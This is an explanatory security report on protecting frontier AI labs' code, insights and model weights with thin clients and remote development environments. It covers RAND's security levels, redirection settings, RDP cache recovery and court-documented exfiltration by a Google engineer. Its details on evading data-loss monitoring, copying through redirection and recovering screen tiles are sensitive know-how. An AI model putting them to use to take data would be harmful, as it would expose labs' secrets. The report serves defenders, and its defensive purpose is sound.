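# Keeping code and model weights off laptops with thin clients and remote development environments

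## What the design is and what it is meant to protect

Thin clients and remote development environments let people work on code and data that stay on servers the organisation can guard. The programs run on those servers too. The endpoint, meaning the laptop, desktop or terminal a person works at, displays the work and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. The idea dates back to mainframe terminals. It is now used at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because foreign intelligence services have good reason to want what those companies know, and their researchers travel with laptops.

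A thief might steal one of those laptops, or border officers might take it away for an hour. A laptop used for work in this field probably holds clones of several code repositories, which are full copies with the history of every change. It probably also holds design documents, months of cached chat, and notebooks, the files in which researchers run experiments and keep the results next to the code. Its saved credentials include keys for logging in to servers, passwords for cloud accounts, and session tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in. Whoever holds a session token can often act as that user without a password or second factor. The laptop may also hold a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). A frontier model's weights often take up a terabyte or more, which a large laptop drive can barely fit, but a small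 experimental model is more likely to be on the laptop.

The US policy research organisation RAND (2024), in a report on protecting model weights, treats this kind of access as ordinary tradecraft. States often get at devices in airports under cover of a security inspection, and capable intelligence services can reach devices left in hotel rooms. In one of the report's examples, news outlets reported that someone was believed to have copied the contents of a laptop belonging to Carlos Gutierrez, a former US commerce secretary, during an official trip to China in late 2007. In another, US border officers detained Sidd Bikkannavar, an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on his return from Chile and pressed him to let them search his NASA-issued phone.

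### From the endpoint to the model

In a remote design, the endpoint first contacts a remote-access gateway, the internet-facing system that checks who the user is and passes the session to the internal network. The work runs behind the gateway in a remote workspace, a server-side machine or container (an isolated part of a server with its own files and programs). The workspace connects to storage, which holds the repositories, datasets and weights, and to compute, the clusters of AI chips that train and run the models.

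To try a change to training code, a researcher types it on a laptop or thin client. The remote workspace saves the file and submits a job, the cluster loads the weights from storage, and a graph or a few lines of log come back to the researcher's screen. The weights move only between storage and the cluster. Whether the code reaches the researcher's device depends on which of several arrangements the lab has chosen.

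A virtual desktop runs entirely on the server, which sends the endpoint only compressed images and sound. Engineers call this pixel streaming, and it allows the endpoint to be very simple. A thin client has a small operating system and is used mainly to connect to the remote session. A zero client has no general-purpose operating system or user storage, and its firmware or a dedicated chip decodes the display and forwards input. People often use ordinary laptops as endpoints too.

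A remote IDE (integrated development environment, a programmer's editor with its tools) runs the editor's interface on the laptop or in its browser, while files, tools and programs stay in the remote workspace. Typing feels more local than on a virtual desktop, and the laptop handles pieces of the actual text instead of a picture of it. A synced workspace keeps a copy of the project files on the laptop and matches it to a remote copy. People class this as remote development because the programs run remotely, but it changes little for the laptop, since the code is still on its drive.

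Whether files stay off the laptop depends more on how a product is configured than on what it is called. Most remote-desktop products offer redirection, which connects the endpoint's clipboard, drives, printers or USB devices to the remote machine. A virtual desktop with drive redirection switched on can put files on the laptop about as easily as a synced workspace does.

### Four attackers

Securing a laptop means defending it against at least four adversaries, and a measure that defeats one may do nothing about another.

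A thief with a powered-off laptop is the easiest threat to stop, and full-disk encryption already provides most of the protection needed. The operating system encrypts whatever it writes to the drive, and the decryption key leaves working memory when the machine shuts down, so a thief who moves the drive to another computer can't read the data. Scarfone, Greene and Souppaya write, in a bulletin for the US standards agency NIST quoted by MeriTalk, that an organisation worried about lost devices can encrypt the storage, encrypt the sensitive data, or not keep sensitive data on the device. If petty theft were the only threat, encryption would nearly always be the better choice, and it would be hard to justify changing how a lab works just to keep data off its laptops.

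A state service has more ways around encryption. RAND describes recording the password with a camera in a hotel room, then using it to open a copy of the encrypted drive. It also describes copying the laptop's working memory, which is usually unencrypted and contains the key while the laptop is on or asleep. Sometimes the encryption product itself fails. In May 2026 a pseudonymous researcher published YellowKey, an attack on BitLocker, the drive encryption built into Windows. Ars Technica's *Zero-day exploit completely defeats default Windows 11 BitLocker protections* (2026) reports that, given physical access, the attack works reliably against default Windows 11 set-ups and takes seconds. The security company Eclypsium (2026) reported that a stolen laptop and a USB stick were enough. It also reported that the researcher was withholding another attack that also defeats the startup PIN, an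 extra code that defenders were rushing to turn on in response. On 5 June the law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *YellowKey Zero-Day and the BitLocker Bypass* (2026), still described the flaw as widely unpatched.

A lab that lets secrets travel in encrypted form is relying on the encryption having no such flaw today, and on nobody finding one while someone else has the machine, though one flaw in one product doesn't discredit disk encryption in general. Encryption also doesn't help once the owner unlocks the device under pressure, which is what the officers wanted from Bikkannavar. An endpoint that stores very little avoids this reliance on encryption. The lab must still be able to cut off a traveller's account quickly, or the officers may get access to a live session instead of a full drive.

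Disk encryption does not protect a laptop in use from malware, because the user has already unlocked the disk. On 11 May 2026, a hacking group inserted 84 malicious files into 42 software packages of TanStack, an open-source toolkit for building web applications. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*, the resulting worm infected two employee devices at OpenAI, and the attackers took credential material from the company's internal code repositories. According to VPNCentral's *OpenAI says two employee devices were hit*, OpenAI said it found no evidence that the attack had compromised user data, production systems or intellectual property.

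The incident only partly supports the case for remote workspaces. Developers install packages where their code runs, so if those two employees had worked in remote workspaces, the worm would quite possibly have infected those, beside the repositories, rather than the laptops. Malware that does get onto the endpoint can record keystrokes, copy the session token or capture the screen, and it can send commands that the remote workspace will accept as the user's. The British term for operating a more trusted system from a less trusted device is browse-up (browse-down is the reverse), and any laptop used to control a hardened server may be an example of it.

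The remote design moves secrets from hundreds of laptop drives to behind a single gateway, which must be reachable from the internet if people are to work from outside. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the gateway software or forges a proof of identity doesn't need a laptop, and may gain more than they would from any single stolen one. RAND's list of attacks includes Storm-0558, an operation in which attackers obtained a cryptographic key, used it to forge login tokens for Microsoft's Outlook email service, and entered the accounts of dozens of organisations. A gateway that accepts login tokens would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

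An insider passes every access check legitimately. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied internal documents to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, more than 14,000 files by the prosecution's count. Prosecutors said he got past Google's monitoring by pasting text and diagrams into the notes app on his work laptop and exporting the notes to his own computer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. On 29 January 2026 a jury found him guilty on all fourteen counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

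Of the four cases, this is the one where the design's value depends most on settings that seem minor. If Google had shown those documents only inside a virtual desktop with copying to the laptop's clipboard disabled, the paste into the laptop's notes app would have failed. Google would also have needed egress control, the rules and limits on what data may leave a network or machine, because Ding could otherwise have sent the files out from the remote side. None of these measures would have stopped him from remembering what he read or photographing the screen with a phone.

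### What RAND asks of laptops and remote work

Two RAND reports give the most developed public account of how much protection is needed against each kind of attacker. The 2024 report sets five security levels for model weights (now written WSL1 to WSL5). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds five for algorithmic insights (ISL1 to ISL5), which are the techniques and know-how behind a model, whether in code, documents, chat or people's heads. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker with a rough budget and includes the levels below it. The table lists what the levels imply for endpoints and remote work.

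| Level | Attacker it should stop | Model weights (WSL) | Algorithmic insights (ISL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Mainly on cloud servers, but other copies may exist | Monitoring software on laptops that store insights |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Only on servers, never on laptops | Laptops may store insights if the lab manages and encrypts them |
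| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million; also insiders | Use through restricted software interfaces; no persistent access | No personal devices; limits on clipboard, screen capture and USB storage |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state backing | Stripped-down devices, such as Chromebooks, for anyone with sensitive access | Remote access only from approved fixed office locations |
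| 5 | A thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and state backing | Isolated networks, apart from production use | No remote work |

Level 4 is the most relevant level for state operations. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run operations of that size more than a hundred times a year, while level 5 covers the few that matter most to them. In 2024, RAND judged level 5 security for model weights unattainable.

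The rules for weights and insights already differ at level 2. Weights must stay on servers, and nobody may turn them into an ordinary file on an ordinary machine. The rule for insights allows laptops to store them, but requires disk encryption on any that do, and explicitly includes local clones of repositories. A lab could therefore meet level 2 for both assets while every researcher carries the training code on an encrypted drive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a lab may aim at different levels for the two assets, and give the example of WSL4 for weights with ISL2 for insights.

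RAND's Level 3 for weights comes close to recommending a remote IDE. Under the rule that no one should have persistent access, it gives the example of web access to code instead of checking the code out locally. But this is only an example within a list of rules for sensitive interactions, chiefly access to the weights and edits to the code that protects them. A lab could follow it fully for that small part of its software and still keep the rest of its research code on laptops.

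For insights, direct rules on remote sessions begin at ISL3. Only company-managed devices may connect, even where a remote desktop would make it technically possible to connect from a personal one. The limits on copying, printing and screen capture apply to remote-access environments as well as to endpoints. A lab that gives its staff virtual desktops but lets them log in from a home PC would fail this level, no matter how little data reached the PC.

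At ISL4, staff may reach systems that contain insights only from a small set of approved, fixed offices with physical, network and monitoring controls. This rules out working while travelling or from coworking desks, even over a secure connection. ISL5 bans all remote work on insights, including through remote-access tools. A laptop that shows only pixels in a hotel room is therefore acceptable only for insights up to the level meant to protect against criminal gangs and insiders. Against a state intelligence service, RAND also calls for a controlled room, though a thin client may still be the right machine to use there.

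These levels are based on pooled judgement. The 2024 report drew on interviews with 32 experts, the 2026 report on a workshop and follow-up conversations with 20, and both also used published cases of espionage and intrusion. The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but less so on the higher ones. In the later study, people with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that the more elaborate physical measures were worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential. Participants also disagreed about how much the measures would reduce productivity. ISL4 is an untested set of measures, but it fairly indicates where informed people think a state attacker would get through without them.

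### Large weights and small insights

The split between the two columns comes from the difference in size between the assets. A terabyte of weights takes about 22 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second line, so a defender watching the line has most of a day to notice. RAND bases explicit output limits on this. A page of notes on a new training method would cross the same line in under a thousandth of a second, and someone could also pass it on without using the line. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most valuable insights are also the most compact. For example, they say the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture modern language models use, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

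A glance may be enough to expose sensitive information. The same report cites experiments from 2016 in which hired testers walked through the offices of 46 companies in eight countries and tried to pick up sensitive information by eye. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes. The figure is weak evidence about the odds at a lab today, because those were ordinary companies a decade ago and "sensitive information" need not include anything as technical as a training recipe. It does suggest that people are bad at noticing someone reading over their shoulder.

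Stolen weights and stolen methods also benefit a thief differently. Anyone with the chips to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen method is of little use without the computing power, data and engineers to train a model, but a rival that has these can apply the method to every model it trains afterwards. Based on evidence from language models up to 2023, RAND estimates that better algorithms increase effective computing power roughly threefold each year. A state that is short of chips might therefore gain more from the methods than from the weights.

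Labs can centralise weights because hardly anyone needs to look at them. A researcher can run a model, fine-tune it and measure the results through an interface without ever receiving the weights, which RAND gives as one reason for concentrating on weights first. There is no such interface for insights. Code sits on developers' drives and in their documents and chat, and although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want labs to move as much of it as possible into central repositories, they call complete isolation "extremely difficult, possibly even infeasible". Even a lab that kept all its code on servers and none on laptops would still have to show it to the people who work on it. The screen image then becomes a route out of the remote workspace, called a display channel, which has to stay open while anyone is working.

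## What data reaches the laptop in each design

Suppose a researcher opens a file of training code, changes one line and saves it. The file has 500 lines (20 kilobytes), and its repository holds 5,000 files of about that size. The researcher has to see the line to change it, so every design sends something to the laptop. Pixel streaming sends a picture of part of the file. A remote IDE sends the file's whole text, whether the editor is a desktop program or a web page. A synced workspace has already copied all 5,000 files to the laptop's drive.

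### Pixel streaming

The laptop sends the mouse click to the server as a position on the screen. The editor on the server reads the file and draws it in a window, and the remote-desktop software compresses the picture and sends it to the laptop. Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), Citrix HDX, PCoIP and Amazon DCV all work roughly this way but compress the picture differently. After the first picture, the server mostly sends changes. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Playbook of the week*, RDP has to send every graphical change on the remote desktop to the client program on the laptop. When the researcher types a new digit, the laptop sends a key code and the server sends back a small patch of the picture.

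A screen shows about 50 lines of code, so the laptop receives about a tenth of the file at a time, as an image. Its memory holds the current image and perhaps some earlier ones. Copying the whole repository from the screen would mean paging through 50,000 screens, which takes nearly 14 hours at one per second, and then running character recognition on the images. A program that encodes data in the screen image could copy it faster. The laptop doesn't need to write any of the file to its drive, although some client programs store pieces of the image there to save bandwidth.

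### A desktop remote IDE

VS Code Remote and JetBrains Gateway run the editor's interface on the laptop, and the terminal, the debugger and most of the language tools on the remote machine. When a researcher opens a 500-line file, all 500 lines cross the network, because the laptop keeps its own copy of the text so that scrolling and typing don't have to wait for the server. Edits are made in that copy first and then sent to the remote machine, which saves the file on its own drive.

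The laptop also receives text from files the researcher never opened. Repository searches return matching lines, and error messages and code completions may quote other files. Over a working day, a fair sample of the codebase may pass through the editor's memory, which also keeps the full text of every open tab.

A remote IDE also lets the laptop request files by name. A script running in the local half of the editor could request all 5,000 files, which total 100 megabytes. The transfer would take eight seconds on a 100-megabit-per-second line, or a few minutes if the script waits for each file before requesting the next. A remote IDE is therefore much closer to a local copy than to pixel streaming in how well it protects the files from someone who controls the laptop.

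Copying and pasting also works differently, because the text is already on the laptop. The ordinary copy command puts it on the laptop's own clipboard, so an administrator has no clipboard redirection to turn off. The lab would have to control the clipboard on the laptop itself.

### A browser-based IDE

Products such as GitHub Codespaces and the open-source code-server can run the same kind of interface in a browser. The browser first downloads the editor, then receives the text of the file over an encrypted connection and keeps it in the tab's memory. Someone reading that memory would find much the same data as with the desktop version.

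The advantages are mostly administrative. The researcher logs in through the browser and needs no SSH key (a file that lets its holder log in to a server) on the laptop. A lab that manages the browser can block downloads and clear stored data at the end of each session, and some business browsers also restrict copying. But a browser extension with permission to read the page can read the code on it, so the lab has to control extensions as well. This design closely matches RAND's example for its third security level, which is web access to code in place of a local checkout. The design keeps the repository off the laptop's drive, but each file a researcher opens still reaches the laptop as text.

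### A synced workspace

A synchronisation tool such as Mutagen, or an editor's automatic upload feature, keeps a folder on the laptop in sync with a folder on the remote machine. Opening a file sends nothing over the network, because the file is already on the laptop. Saving it sends the change to the remote machine, and when a colleague's script changes a file there, the tool automatically copies the new version to the laptop.

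If the tool also copies the repository's hidden history folder, the laptop's drive holds every past version of the code, including passwords committed by mistake and later removed. Users can exclude folders, and they usually exclude checkpoints and datasets because a terabyte takes too long to copy. The weights therefore tend to stay on the server for convenience. The code and any notes on training methods saved next to it are small enough to copy.

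### Pieces of the screen in the RDP cache

RDP often leaves parts of the remote screen on the laptop, although people sometimes describe pixel streaming as leaving nothing there. The Windows client divides the screen into small tiles and saves some of them on the laptop's drive, so that the server needn't resend them when the same piece of picture appears again. Pen Test Partners' *The Remote Desktop Puzzle* locates this bitmap cache in the user's profile folder, where the user, or anyone who has unlocked the drive, can read it.

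The tiles are 64 pixels square, according to SC Media's *RDP forensics turns hackers tool against them*. At a common font size, a tile would hold roughly eight characters on each of three lines, and a full high-definition screen would need about 510 tiles. Anyone reading the cache therefore has to piece the tiles together, and government agencies have published free tools to help. BMC-Tools, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, extracts the tiles, and RdpCacheStitcher suggests which ones fit together. Ecosyste.ms' *RdpCacheStitcher*, a software directory entry, attributes the second tool to the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. According to the tool's description, reproduced by Kali Linux Tutorials, it can produce useful images "or even full screenshots".

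Investigators have used the method in real cases. SC Media describes one in which experts recovered a sensitive document that a hacking group had viewed, from the tiles alone. Insinuator's *Jigsaw RDPuzzle* (2025) describes another, in which an attacker had taken over a company's server and used it to open RDP sessions to the company's customers. Fragments in that server's cache helped the investigators work out what the attacker had done on the customers' machines. The technique would work just as well for an intelligence service that had a researcher's laptop.

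An attacker is unlikely to recover a whole repository from the cache, because newer tiles replace older ones and many tiles show only parts of a toolbar. A page of notes on a training method, left on the screen for ten minutes, is more likely to be recoverable, and a page may be enough to reveal an algorithmic insight. Administrators can turn off persistent bitmap caching with a checkbox in the Windows client, and Microsoft's *Bitmap and Caching Properties of IMsRdpClientAdvancedSettings (Compact 7)* (2014) documents the equivalent setting for programs that embed the client. Citrix, PCoIP and DCV clients have their own caching arrangements, so the findings about RDP don't necessarily apply to them.

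### What editors, browsers and the operating system leave behind

When the researcher has changed the line but not yet saved it, VS Code backs up the file so that the edit survives a crash. The desktop version writes this backup, with all 500 lines, to the laptop, even when the file itself is on a remote machine. VS Code deletes the backup after a save, though the data may remain on the drive for a while. When the editor is connected to a remote machine, it stores local history, the earlier saved versions of files, on that machine instead. The laptop also keeps lists of recently opened files and folders, whose names alone can reveal what a team is working on.

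AI coding assistants are a newer source of data left on the laptop. Transcripts stay on the remote machine if the assistant runs in the remote terminal, but if it runs in the part of the editor on the laptop, the laptop may keep the conversation, including any code the researcher or the assistant quoted.

A browser-based editor may also back up unsaved text in the browser's built-in database, which is stored as files on the laptop's drive. The browser also stores the cookies that keep the user logged in. Clearing this data when the browser closes removes most of the problem, but doesn't help if someone takes the laptop while the browser is open.

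These details change between releases, so a lab would do better to test its own set-up than to rely on a product's reputation. One simple test is to put an unusual string in a remote file, open the file, edit it without saving, cut the power, and search the laptop's whole drive for the string.

A search like that may find the string in places the editor never wrote to. When a computer runs short of memory, the operating system moves some of it to a swap file on the drive. When a laptop hibernates, it saves the contents of memory to the drive before switching off. Either process can write to the drive text that a remote IDE kept "only in memory", or the last picture from a virtual desktop. Full-disk encryption normally covers these files, which is another reason to keep it on even when the laptop is supposed to hold nothing sensitive. A flaw like YellowKey, the BitLocker attack of May 2026,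 would therefore matter even to a lab that had moved all its code to servers. Turning off hibernation helps, but the user then has to shut the laptop down fully each time or let it drain the battery while it sleeps.

Saved credentials may be the most damaging data left on the laptop. A developer who connects with VS Code Remote often has an SSH private key stored in a file, along with a configuration file that names the lab's internal machines. A remote-desktop client may have saved a password, and a browser may have saved cookies. A key is a few kilobytes at most, but if the gateway accepts it from another computer, a thief can use it to fetch the whole repository. A passphrase on the key slows the thief down. A key that a hardware chip generates and never releases is better, because a copy of the drive then contains no usable key, although malware on a running laptop may still be able to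 use the key or steal the session token.

### Redirection

Redirection carries data alongside the picture, and it can undo most of the protection that pixel streaming provides. With clipboard redirection, the researcher can copy all 500 lines in the remote editor and paste them into a program on the laptop. With drive redirection, the laptop's drive appears inside the remote desktop, and saving a file there writes it to the laptop. Printer redirection lets a remote program print locally, and if the selected printer is a program that makes PDFs, the result is a file on the laptop. USB redirection connects a device to the remote machine as though it were plugged in there, so the researcher can copy files straight to a memory stick.

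Su (2025) announced in *Host pool redirection defaults changing in Azure Virtual Desktop* that Microsoft's cloud desktop service would turn off the clipboard, drives, USB devices and printers by default in all new host pools (groups of remote machines that share their settings). The table compares the earlier defaults, from Microsoft's *Customize RDP properties*, with the current ones, from its *Supported RDP properties*.

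| Route | Property that controls it | Earlier default | Present default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipboard | redirectclipboard | Open | Closed |
| Drives | drivestoredirect | Open, all drives | Closed |
| Printers | redirectprinters | Open | Closed |
| USB devices | usbdevicestoredirect | Open, all devices | Closed |
| Cameras and similar devices | devicestoredirect | Open, all devices | Open, all devices |
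| Serial ports | redirectcomports | Open | Open |

The change did not affect existing host pools. A lab that set up its virtual desktops in 2024 and has not revisited their settings may still have every route in the table open. Microsoft made the same change to Windows 365, its service of individual cloud PCs, but only for machines that customers set up or set up again afterwards.

Even the new defaults leave a gap, because the property for cameras stays open and also covers other devices that use the Media Transfer Protocol. Many Android phones use that protocol to show their storage to a computer, so a lab that relies on the defaults may block memory sticks without blocking phones. Smart cards and security keys also stay open by default, which is reasonable because they carry login requests and people need them to sign in.

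On Azure Virtual Desktop, an administrator sets these properties for the whole pool. For a direct connection to a single remote PC, they are in an .rdp file on the user's side, which an insider can edit, so the remote PC itself has to block redirection. Windows does not block clipboard redirection by default, according to Microsoft's *Configure clipboard redirection over the Remote Desktop Protocol*. An administrator has to enable the "Do not allow Clipboard redirection" policy. offsec.nl's *Do not allow Clipboard redirection* reproduces the policy's text. Similar policies exist for the other routes.

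Few developers will put up with having no clipboard, so vendors offer partial limits. Microsoft's *Configure the clipboard transfer direction and types of data* explains how administrators can let text into the session but not out of it, or allow only certain formats. The limit on direction is the useful one here, because source code is plain text and a rule that allows only plain text would still let it out. Turning off drive redirection also stops people copying whole files through the clipboard, at least in the sessions covered by Microsoft's *Copy and paste do not work*, but they can still open a file and copy its contents. Microsoft's *Context-based Redirections (Preview)* describes a newer feature that makes each route depend on conditions at login. A lab could, for example, allow the clipboard only on laptops that meet its security rules.

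Other vendors have similar controls. In an older release of VMware's Horizon, a virtual-desktop product that can use PCoIP, users could by default copy text from the laptop to the remote machine but not back. An administrator could also allow copying to the laptop, with a limit of about 65 megabytes per copy, which is enough for more than 3,000 of the 5,000 files in the example. In a later release, according to VMware, the clipboard shared a connection with the screen image and needed no separate port. A firewall that filters by port therefore could not block the clipboard without also blocking the screen image. Amazon DCV has a permissions file with separate entries for copying out, pasting in, uploading and downloading.

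Redirection can also expose the laptop to the remote machine. Attackers email .rdp files that, when opened, connect the laptop to a server they control and may share the laptop's drives and clipboard with it, according to Help Net Security's *Windows is getting stronger RDP file protections to fight phishing attacks*. Even if the laptop holds no code, its drives may still contain the SSH keys. Since April 2026, Windows has listed the resources an .rdp file would share before it connects, and each stays off until the user accepts it, according to Microsoft's *April 14, 2026—KB5083768 (OS Build 28000.1836)* (2026).

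### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

The best-documented theft from an AI company's laptop required no special software. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how Linwei Ding, the Google engineer discussed earlier, copied data from Google's files into Apple Notes on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. Much of what he took was documentation, such as chip specifications and design documents for the software that runs Google's AI chips.

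Google's data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers to and from the company's network. According to the indictment, Ding's method helped him avoid immediate detection. The indictment doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a PDF made from pasted notes no longer resembles the original file, which makes it harder for file-tracking software to recognise.

Google first caught him over more files that he uploaded to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. He was in China at the time, and Google automatically limited network access for staff travelling there. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On about 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It cut off his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his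 past network activity. That search first revealed the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. In December he had also downloaded the stolen material to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

The department gave smaller figures for the theft than the 14,000 files reported in press coverage of the trial. It cited more than 1,000 files in the indictment and more than 2,000 pages when it announced the verdict. These totals may not measure the same thing.

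In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret counts stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

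The case is therefore weak evidence about how a state service would operate. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The laptop is still a concern, because even a feeble effort went unnoticed for a year and a half at a company with more security staff than most AI labs.

Neither kind of remote IDE would by itself have blocked Ding's first step, because the text would have been on his MacBook, ready to paste into Notes. A virtual desktop with the clipboard disabled would have blocked it. A lab that uses a remote IDE to prevent similar copying would also need to control what other programs on the laptop can do with copied text.

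### What a thief could recover

Now suppose the researcher has opened 40 of the 5,000 files during the day. Five are still open, and one has unsaved changes. The laptop stores login credentials, and the lab has not yet noticed that the machine is missing.

If the laptop is fully off and its disk encryption holds, the thief gets nothing readable under any design. The table's first column therefore assumes that the thief has bypassed the encryption. The second column covers an unlocked laptop that has lost its network connection, perhaps because the thief has put it in a shielded bag to stop the lab from locking it. A sleeping laptop is closer to this case than to the first, because its memory is still powered. The third column covers a live session, in which the thief can do whatever the researcher could. Model weights appear only in this column, and only if the researcher's account can read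 them.

| Design | Powered off, encryption defeated | Unlocked, no network | Unlocked, session live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel streaming, with cache and redirection off | Gateway address and saved logins; perhaps a screen image in swap or hibernation files | The picture on the screen | Anything the account can open, one screen at a time |
| Pixel streaming, with cache and redirection on | The same, plus screen fragments from earlier sessions and any files already copied out | The picture, the screen fragments, the clipboard and any files already copied out | All 5,000 files, copied to the laptop or a USB stick |
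| Desktop remote IDE | The unsaved file in full, recent file names and SSH keys; perhaps parts of the other 39 files in swap or hibernation files | Five open files in full, traces of the other 35, and SSH keys | All 5,000 files within minutes, and a terminal on the remote machine |
| Browser-based IDE | Cookies and perhaps the unsaved file; perhaps parts of other files in swap or hibernation files | Five open files in full and the cookies | All 5,000 files, more slowly if the lab blocks downloads, and usually a terminal |
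| Synced workspace | All 5,000 files, their history if the tool copies it, and SSH keys | The same | The same, plus new changes as they arrive and whatever else the saved logins open |

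## How thin and zero clients work, and how they are attacked

An ordinary laptop writes to its drive in so many places that a lab can hardly be sure what the drive holds. Thin and zero clients avoid most of this by giving programs almost nowhere permanent to write. Ideally the device is stateless, meaning it starts from the same software every time and keeps nothing from the session after it is turned off. Real products come fairly close, but researchers keep finding flaws in how they start up and in the servers that manage them.

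### From power-on to power-off

When someone switches on a thin client, the processor first runs the firmware, a low-level program stored in a chip on the main board. If Secure Boot is on, the firmware checks the digital signature on the boot loader before running it. The boot loader then checks and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker needs either a signing key or a mistake in one of the checks to change anything in this chain.

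The kernel loads the rest of the operating system from a read-only file, the system image. Programs need to write temporary files, so the system lets them use part of the working memory as if it were a drive. A few things must survive a restart, such as network settings, the address of the lab's servers and the device's certificate. *High Assurance Endpoints* (2020), a paper from Becrypt, a British company that sells a secure thin-client system, recommends encrypting these too.

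Next, the device identifies itself with a private key. In a good design, the key is stored in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that can use the key but never releases it. The user logs in separately, for instance with a smartcard. The device then contacts a broker, a server behind the gateway that finds the user's remote workspace and sets up the connection. From then on, the device decodes screen images and forwards keystrokes. When the user switches it off, the contents of its memory fade, including the last image and the session token.

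A zero client has less to start than a thin client because its firmware only has to set up a chip that decodes one or two display protocols, such as PCoIP. In 2016 CESG, then the British government's information security authority, certified two stateless PCoIP devices made by Amulet Hotkey, according to Global Security Mag's *Amulet Hotkey PCoIP Zero Clients Certified as Secure by UK Government* (2016). They passed at Foundation Grade, which covered good commercial practice but not resistance to state attackers.

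### Which device suits which design

The device limits which remote designs can be used. An ordinary laptop supports all of them, including a synced workspace, but a zero client can't run a remote IDE.

| Device | What it runs | What it keeps when off | What it can be used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero client | Firmware and a decoding chip | Settings and perhaps a certificate | Pixel streaming over its built-in protocols |
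| Thin client | A small operating system, several viewers and often a browser | System image, settings, certificates and perhaps logs | Pixel streaming, and a browser-based IDE if it has a browser |
| Locked-down Chromebook-style laptop | An operating system built around a browser | An encrypted user profile with cookies and downloads, unless the lab has it cleared at logout | Pixel streaming and a browser-based IDE |
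| Ordinary laptop with a viewer | A full operating system and any program | Whatever the viewer and every other program wrote | Every design |

The Chromebook is the obvious compromise for people who travel, and RAND names it as an example of the stripped-down device it calls for at level 4 for weights. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024), ChromeOS generally doesn't let users run downloaded files, and it confines apps and websites to sandboxes, which limit the damage a malicious program can do. ChromeOS also offers developers a contained Linux environment that can run downloaded programs, but a lab that has moved development to remote workspaces has little reason to leave the Linux environment on.

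Atredis Partners' *Google ChromeOS Competitive Analysis* (2024) makes the general point that Windows 11 and macOS support more kinds of work, and that each added function gives attackers another target. By that reasoning, the zero client should be the safest of the four, although fewer people examine its code. Becrypt, which sells a competing product, concedes that attacking a thin or zero client takes more specialist skill, but warns that many have fewer built-in defences than a desktop and that a successful attack may be much harder to detect. Flaws found since then mostly support its warning.

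### How a device proves what software it runs

Secure Boot blocks software without a valid signature, but a server at the other end of a network can't see whether the check took place. Measured boot produces evidence that the server can examine. Before each stage of start-up runs the next, it computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM has a set of registers that reset when the machine restarts. It never simply stores a new hash in a register, but mixes it with what is already there:

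new value = hash(old value followed by the component's hash)

The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they load. Malware that loads as the fourth component can't remove its own hash, because the third component recorded that hash before the malware ran.

Remote attestation then gets this evidence to the server:

1. The server sends the device a random number.
2. The TPM signs the number together with its register values, using a key that never leaves the TPM.
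3. The device returns the signed values and a log of everything it measured.
4. The server checks the signature, recalculates the register values from the log, and compares each hash in the log with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the gateway lets the user log in.

The random number stops an attacker from recording a healthy device's answer and replaying it later from an infected one. This works only if the server checks that the number in the answer is the one it just sent. zkSecurity summarises a paper which found that the reference TPM scheme of Project Veraison, a set of open-source attestation tools, lacked this check.

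Measuring all the software on an ordinary laptop, through to its applications, is very hard because it has thousands of programs that update on different days. A thin client's system image is a single file that changes a few times a year, so the list of approved hashes can be short. CESG tested this idea in a research project called CloudClient, which later passed to CESG's successor, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). CESG wanted civil servants to be able to reach their own department's services from another department's premises and equipment, without either department having to assume that the other was secure.

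*CloudClient* (Parsons, 2019) gives the fullest account. The project built a small operating system that did little more than run a browser. It measured the firmware, operating system and applications, and a TPM signed the results. Users logged in with smartcards, and departments exchanged proof of identity through SAML, a standard for passing logins between organisations. The *Paradox Datasheet* (2022) adds that the design avoided writing sensitive data to storage. Several government departments later adopted the approach.

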